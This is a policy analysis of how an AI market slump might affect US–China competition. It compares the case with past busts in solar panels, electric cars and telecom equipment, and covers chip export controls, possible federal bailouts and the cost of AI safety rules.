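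American start-ups had also bet heavily on thin-film panels, which use little or no silicon. This looked sensible in 2007, when the price of silicon rose about tenfold within months. The price then collapsed as new silicon plants opened and the recession began. Chinese manufacturers, which mostly made ordinary silicon panels, suffered less. Of 34 thin-film start-ups in one study, 27 had left the industry by 2015. MiaSolé, one of the best-known, had raised more than $500 million, but China's Hanergy bought it for just $30 million. The American battery maker A123 Systems went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese car-parts company bought most of it.

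Chinese manufacturers lost money as well. In a group of large, mostly Chinese manufacturers, the median company lost 40 cents on every dollar of sales in 2011 and 30 cents in 2012. They could keep operating because state banks had offered the industry more than $40 billion in credit. The government also created demand at home. China installed less than 1% of the world's new solar panels in 2008 and nearly 30% in 2013, almost all of them Chinese.

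China kept its lead in solar manufacturing, although some observers at the time thought it was losing. *Why China is losing the solar wars* (Powell, 2012) pointed out that shares in two leading companies, LDK Solar and Suntech, had fallen by 80% and 87% in a year. Both companies collapsed in 2013. Lux Research forecast more accurately that many Chinese companies would fail but the country would keep its lead, as pv magazine reported in *China to remain on top despite looming shakeout*. By 2024 China made 92% of the world's solar cells, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. The fall in Chinese AI shares in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that China is dropping out of the AI race.

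It is harder to say how much of China's success came from subsidies. ITIF describes a study that found Chinese panels were about 20% cheaper than American ones in 2012. Subsidies explained a sixth of the difference, and larger factories and better supply chains explained the rest. ITIF calls the distinction between subsidies and scale meaningless, arguing that the companies could not have built such large factories without state credit and a protected home market. Atkinson also works at ITIF, so the two accounts that put the most weight on Chinese state support come from the same think tank. American investors also put about $7 billion into the Chinese industry from December 2005 to the end of 2007, and German companies sold it complete production lines.

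The timing also makes it unlikely that the Western bust gave China its lead. Chinese companies already made about half of the world's solar cells in 2010, before most of the Western failures. Chinese competition helped cause the bust, and Allison fears that cheap Chinese models could hurt American AI developers in a similar way.

China took the technical lead even later. Nahm (2022) told a US congressional commission that China had invested in manufacturing capacity for new energy technologies as well as in research. ITIF worried in 2020 that the resulting glut had left solar research short of money. But China's share of the world's solar patent applications rose from 13% in 2004 to about 65% in 2024, and a Chinese company holds the efficiency record for cells that combine silicon with a newer material, perovskite. Manufacturing experience may have helped Chinese companies become inventors,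 as Cytera expects it to help Chinese AI, but this took about two decades.

### Electric cars

According to Wang, about 500 electric car ventures appeared in China from 2015 to 2019, and roughly 400 closed after the government began reducing subsidies. The bust was smaller than these numbers suggest. The Truth About Cars' *Doing the Math Yields More Bad News for China's Auto Industry* (2019) cites a count of 486 registered manufacturers that year, more than triple the number two years before. But a company can register without building a car. Fortune's *BYD unleashes an EV industry reckoning that alarms Beijing* (2025) reports that the number of electric car makers didn't start to fall until 2024. If so, most of the 400 were probably never serious manufacturers.

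Some of the others built cars mainly to collect subsidies. Bloomberg's *China’s Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate* describes Zhidou, which sold about 100,000 tiny cars from 2015 to 2017, some with a range of only 62 miles. In 2018 the government stopped subsidising cars with a range below 93 miles, and Zhidou's sales suffered. The state did save some companies, as when the city of Hefei rescued Nio.

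The strongest companies kept growing. In 2025 China's BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars and overtook America's Tesla, which sold 1.64 million. China made 16 million of the nearly 22 million electric cars produced worldwide that year, according to IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), which includes plug-in hybrids. A price war had cut profits at home, so manufacturers looked for customers abroad, and exports doubled to more than 2.5 million. Exports reached 4 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s NEV exports surge 130% in Jan-Sep* (2026).

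Export figures overstate how many foreign customers these companies have won. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) finds that more than 1 million electric cars exported from China over 18 months had not yet been registered as sold abroad. Total car sales within China fell by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, so some manufacturers may have been shipping cars they couldn't sell at home. Chinese companies still have an advantage, because their production costs are about 35% lower than those in advanced economies.

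China gained in electric cars without a comparable bust in the United States. Tesla grew for most of the period, but BYD grew faster. A challenger can therefore overtake the leading country's top company even if that country has no slump.

### What the challengers had

In the table, "challenger" means whoever was trying to overtake the leading companies, such as the Chinese electric car manufacturers that were competing with Tesla.

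| | Telephone equipment | Solar panels | Internet services | Electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader before the bust | United States and Canada | Japan and Germany | United States | China in output, Tesla among companies |
| Leader about ten years later | Ericsson, then Huawei | China | United States | China (after six years) |
| Challenger near the frontier | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage from manufacturing scale | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
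| Patient finance for the challenger | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Protected demand for the challenger | Yes | Yes | Only in China | Yes |

AI clearly meets one of these conditions, since Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. They also have some protected demand, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in mainland China. But their customers pay little. Chinese solar companies benefited more from their home market because the government guaranteed a good price for solar electricity. Chinese AI companies might do best abroad in the same places as Chinese car makers. Outside China, Europe and the United States, imports from China made up 55% of electric car sales in 2025. Trade barriers have kept their share much lower in Europe and the United States.

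Patient finance doesn't clearly favour China in AI. Chinese state money mostly supports chips and data centres, while the country's model developers depend more on private investors. Some American companies also have owners who can ignore pressure from the stock market for years, as Ericsson's did. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold about half at its parent company, Alphabet. These founders could keep funding AI research through a slump, although lenders might limit their spending.

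The biggest uncertainty is whether AI models behave like manufactured goods. Each time the total number of solar panels ever made doubles, their price falls by about 20%:

price = starting price × 0.8^n

Here n is the number of doublings. After nine doublings, panels that once cost $100 cost about $13. Companies that make many panels learn to waste less material and run their machines faster, so they can cut prices and win more customers.

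A language model is different because nearly all the development cost comes before the first sale, and another copy of the weights costs almost nothing. Serving millions of people can teach a developer to run models more cheaply and may provide useful data, but it doesn't make the next training run cheaper the way making panels makes the next panel cheaper. A manufacturer also gets paid for each panel, whereas an American cloud company can sell access to a Chinese open-weight model without paying its developer. Models are most like manufactured goods in routine work, where customers choose mainly on price.

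AI chips are manufactured goods, like solar panels, but the leader in chips already has the advantage of scale. Nvidia will ship about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, a difference of 4.7 doublings. If chip costs fell as much with each doubling of output as solar prices did, and each company learned only from its own output, Nvidia's cost for a given amount of computing power would be about 35% of Huawei's. This is only an illustration, because it uses one year's output instead of all past output, and chipmakers also learn from their suppliers. But it shows why China can't simply repeat in AI chips what it did in solar panels.

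These four cases can't show which condition matters most, because Chinese companies met all the conditions wherever China gained. The cases also overlap. The telephone equipment and internet companies went through the same crash, and much the same Chinese industrial policy supported solar panels and electric cars. People often bring up these cases in debates about AI, partly because the outcomes were dramatic. A full list of investment busts would include many that changed no country's position and that few people remember.

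China's circumstances were also different. Its wages were low when its solar and telephone equipment companies began to grow, and it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which made exporting easier. Chinese AI companies are now trying to expand while the United States restricts the chips they can buy and considers banning more of their equipment.

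## What would the US government do in a downturn?

In a downturn, chipmakers would press the US government to let them sell more to China, and AI companies might ask it for money. The government could refuse the chipmakers more easily than it could replace the lost investment, because it spends only a tiny fraction of what private companies spend on AI.

### Unsold chips

Export controls cost American companies little while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell to someone else any chip that it can't sell to China. In a slump, some of those chips would go unsold. Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, warns of the consequences in War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025). Webster doesn't think a bubble is certain, or perhaps even likely, but expects a serious correction to go roughly like this:

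1. American companies order fewer chips, and a glut develops.
2. Chipmakers' earnings fall, and they ask Washington to relax the controls.
3. The economy goes into recession, and politicians look to China, the world's second-largest economy, for trade.
4. The Chinese government asks for advanced chips in return, and perhaps for concessions on Taiwan.

The recession could be severe. Webster cites an estimate by Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, that a correction would cost American households $20 trillion.

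The chipmakers would probably start by asking to sell China inference chips, which are better at running finished models than at training new ones. Webster thinks even these would help China a good deal. Developers can use chips such as Nvidia's H20 to fine-tune powerful models, and the Chinese military could use them in robots and underwater drones.

A glut would also weaken Taiwan, where the chip industry accounted for 13–15% of the economy in 2023. Washington values Taiwan partly for its chips, and Webster fears that a government with little attachment to the island might bargain it away. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Webster names no official who has proposed such a trade, and it would be self-defeating, since Taiwan's factories make the chips that export controls keep from China. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reports that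 in August 2026 Taiwan still featured prominently in both chambers' proposals for the annual defence bill.

The US government relaxed the controls even without a slump. In December 2025, within weeks of Webster's article, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, although customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could make.

### First access and a legal floor

Webster's first remedy was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Microsoft, a large chip buyer, supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The Senate included it in its defence bill, but the House did not. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN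 AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes as a major win for Nvidia.

A weaker form of first access entered the export rules a month later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies apply to sell the H200 and similar chips to China if they certify, among other things, that:

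- the exports won't delay any American order
- making the chips won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to American customers

The first two conditions would do little in the situation that worries Webster. In a glut, American customers would already have all the chips they wanted, so exports wouldn't delay anyone's order. Only the 50% cap would still matter. If American customers had bought 2 million units of a chip, for example, China could receive up to 1 million. The GAIN AI Act had the same weakness, because the right to buy first matters less when chips are plentiful.

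Export controls written into law would last better, because an administration can rewrite its own rules but needs Congress to change a law. Webster wanted any substantial loosening to require a vote. As of 9 December 2026, Congress was about to pass something close to this, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The House's final version of the defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If it became law in December, the ban would last until at least mid-2028, but a slump that began in 2027 could outlast it. The ban would probably not cover the H200, because that chip belongs to the generation before Blackwell.

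The US government was therefore tightening controls while AI shares fell. Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and in November the administration had also restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. This counts somewhat against Webster's prediction, but it was a weak test because Nvidia had no surplus chips to sell and allegations about smuggled chips had turned both parties against the company.

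### Would sales keep China dependent?

Chipmakers say that exports keep China dependent on American technology. A developer that has written its software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to move to Huawei's, and Huawei has less money for research if Nvidia takes its customers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that the act would speed up China's AI effort and stop American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* adds that the act would restrict even chips that pose no threat to national security.

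Webster answers that the Chinese government won't accept dependence on foreign AI chips for long. In its 2017 AI plan, the government set a goal of leading the world by 2030. Webster expects it to buy chips from foreign companies only until Chinese companies can replace them, as it did with cars, batteries and solar panels.

Events since then partly support both sides. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Huawei's chips, so China does depend on Nvidia to some extent. But the Chinese government restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them, which suggests that it won't let this dependence last. The restrictions also limit the harm that Webster predicts, because China can't benefit from chips it doesn't buy. A slump might change the Chinese government's mind. Nvidia would have to cut prices, and Chinese companies short of cash would find a cheap H200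 hard to turn down. Those sales could also benefit American research if they helped Nvidia pay for its next generation of chips.

### Could public money replace private money?

American companies are putting roughly $800 billion into data centres in 2026. Federal spending on AI is on a different scale.

| Federal spending | Amount | Compared with $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, per year in the mid-2020s | About $3 billion | 0.4% |
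| Pentagon contracts with four AI developers, 2025 | Up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 financial year | $13.4 billion | 1.7% |

The four contracts were worth up to $200 million each. Most of the money for autonomous systems was for drones and other vehicles, so little of it would reach language model developers. Even five times as much would equal only about 8% of private spending.

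The US government can spend far more in an emergency. In 2008 Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the banks. But the Treasury mostly bought shares and made loans, and it got most of the money back, whereas AI companies need new chips every year. If private spending halved, replacing the lost half would cost $400 billion a year, or a little over 1% of national output, on top of a deficit of nearly 6%.

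Keeping research going would be much cheaper. Four frontier programmes at $5 billion each would cost $20 billion a year, and American developers could run them on chips already in the country. They would have to work on a smaller scale than they do now. The money would not sustain the construction boom, but it might keep the best American teams together through a slump of a few years.

### Rescues and shareholdings

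In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" borrowing for data centres. She soon withdrew the remark, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't want such guarantees. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," because other developers would take the place of any that failed. Later that month he also wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, which is the kind of reason governments usually give when they do rescue an industry.

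According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has refused to make the government a "liability shield" for AI developers. Bessent was talking about liability for harm AI might do, not about companies' debts, so his refusal doesn't rule out a financial rescue.

Opponents of a bailout are already organising. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urges Democrats to rule out public money for the industry in advance and under any circumstances. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, argue that a bill to speed up construction permits is already effectively a bailout. The campaign is narrower than it looks, because Gyauch-Lewis works for the Revolving Door Project and Scherer also wrote *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*,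 a report for the Open Markets Institute. Open supporters of a bailout are harder to find, but they would have little reason to speak up before a large company was in trouble.

The government could also buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the chipmaker in grants. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, an article for the conservative magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) says that Trump was considering stakes in AI companies and objects that such stakes would concentrate power in Washington. A stake would fund research only if the government bought new shares from the company instead of existing ones from investors.

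Owning shares would also give the government a financial interest in the company's sales, including sales to China. It already takes 25% of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China. That money would be harder to give up in a recession, when tax revenue falls.

Some preparation would cost very little. Cytera wants American and European regulators to make companies disclose their guarantees, stakes in their customers, prepayments, promises of minimum revenue and agreements to buy data centre capacity. Banks would test their projects against half-empty data centres, higher power prices, chips that lose value quickly and customers that default. These measures would not prevent a slump, and bad test results might even set off a correction. But the Treasury would know which companies were insolvent and which were only short of cash, and a rescue works much better for a company that can eventually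 repay.

### The task force and the new Congress

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Clayton's job suggests that the task force will focus mainly on security, so the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would probably handle a financial crisis.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to the publication Transformer, this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

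The two parties differ less over chips. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit. Senate Democrats had also pressed Trump on the subject when he met Chinese president Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

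The new Congress would therefore probably resist looser controls, even in a recession. Its response to a request for money is harder to predict. Warren has promised to fight for limits on AI development, but Democrats might not want to refuse help while their voters are losing jobs.

### Does regulation lose the race?

The fear of losing to China is also an argument against regulation, and a slump would make that argument more appealing because companies would have less money to comply with rules. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped an American coding leaderboard in July 2026, Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said data centre bans and regulation are "how you lose the AI race", according to the newsletter Debate Arguments.

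The newsletter replies that the United States has about 4,540 data centres to China's 369, so it would keep a tenfold lead even if it stopped building. But this tally counts a small server room the same as a giant AI campus. In AI computing power, the American lead is about seven to one. If American computing power stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would catch up in 2.8 years. A real moratorium would shrink the lead more slowly, because companies could put newer chips into existing buildings and build more abroad. Still, Sacks has a reasonable case against a long national ban.

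The case against safety rules is much weaker. Scott Alexander had already tried to work out their cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Alexander looked mainly at proposals such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would have the largest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The estimate has four steps:

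1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, so a large company might spend $25 million.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth or less.
3. People at AI developers thought that staff, complexity and delay would bring the cost to about 1%, and a later round of rules might add another 1%.
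4. An American developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could then train one about 9.8 times as big.

The training cost is the most doubtful number. Huxiu estimated that a new round of competition between frontier models would cost only several billion dollars, so the table repeats the calculation for smaller budgets. Its last two columns multiply the $25 million by ten, as Alexander's contacts suggested.

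| Training budget | Tests alone | With staff and delay | What is left of a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 9.97 |
| $25 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 9.9 |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 9.5 |
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 25% | 8.0 |

Alexander's conclusion holds for a training budget of $5 billion and starts to weaken at $1 billion. A slump would make the rules more expensive relative to training budgets, which would shrink while the cost of testing stayed about the same. But the rules would still reduce the lead far less than the slump itself would.

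Delays could matter more than lost money. If a leading developer's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate in the MIT model of rich and poor developers, a 2% cut would set it back about three days. Holding back a finished model for a month of extra tests would use up a third of a three-month lead. But the developer could continue its research during that month, and Chinese developers couldn't distil a model that wasn't yet on sale.

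Rules for AI users could do more harm, as Alexander accepts. Colorado's 2024 AI act requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Some might decide not to use AI, and more compute wouldn't make up for that. Safety rules could even help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models' weights from theft, and location tags on chips would make smuggling harder.

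Alexander considers chip exports far more important than any of these rules, and points out that Sacks opposed safety regulation while supporting exports. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of a top chip to China. Washington has so far approved only the older H200, and Nvidia's sales in China have stalled.
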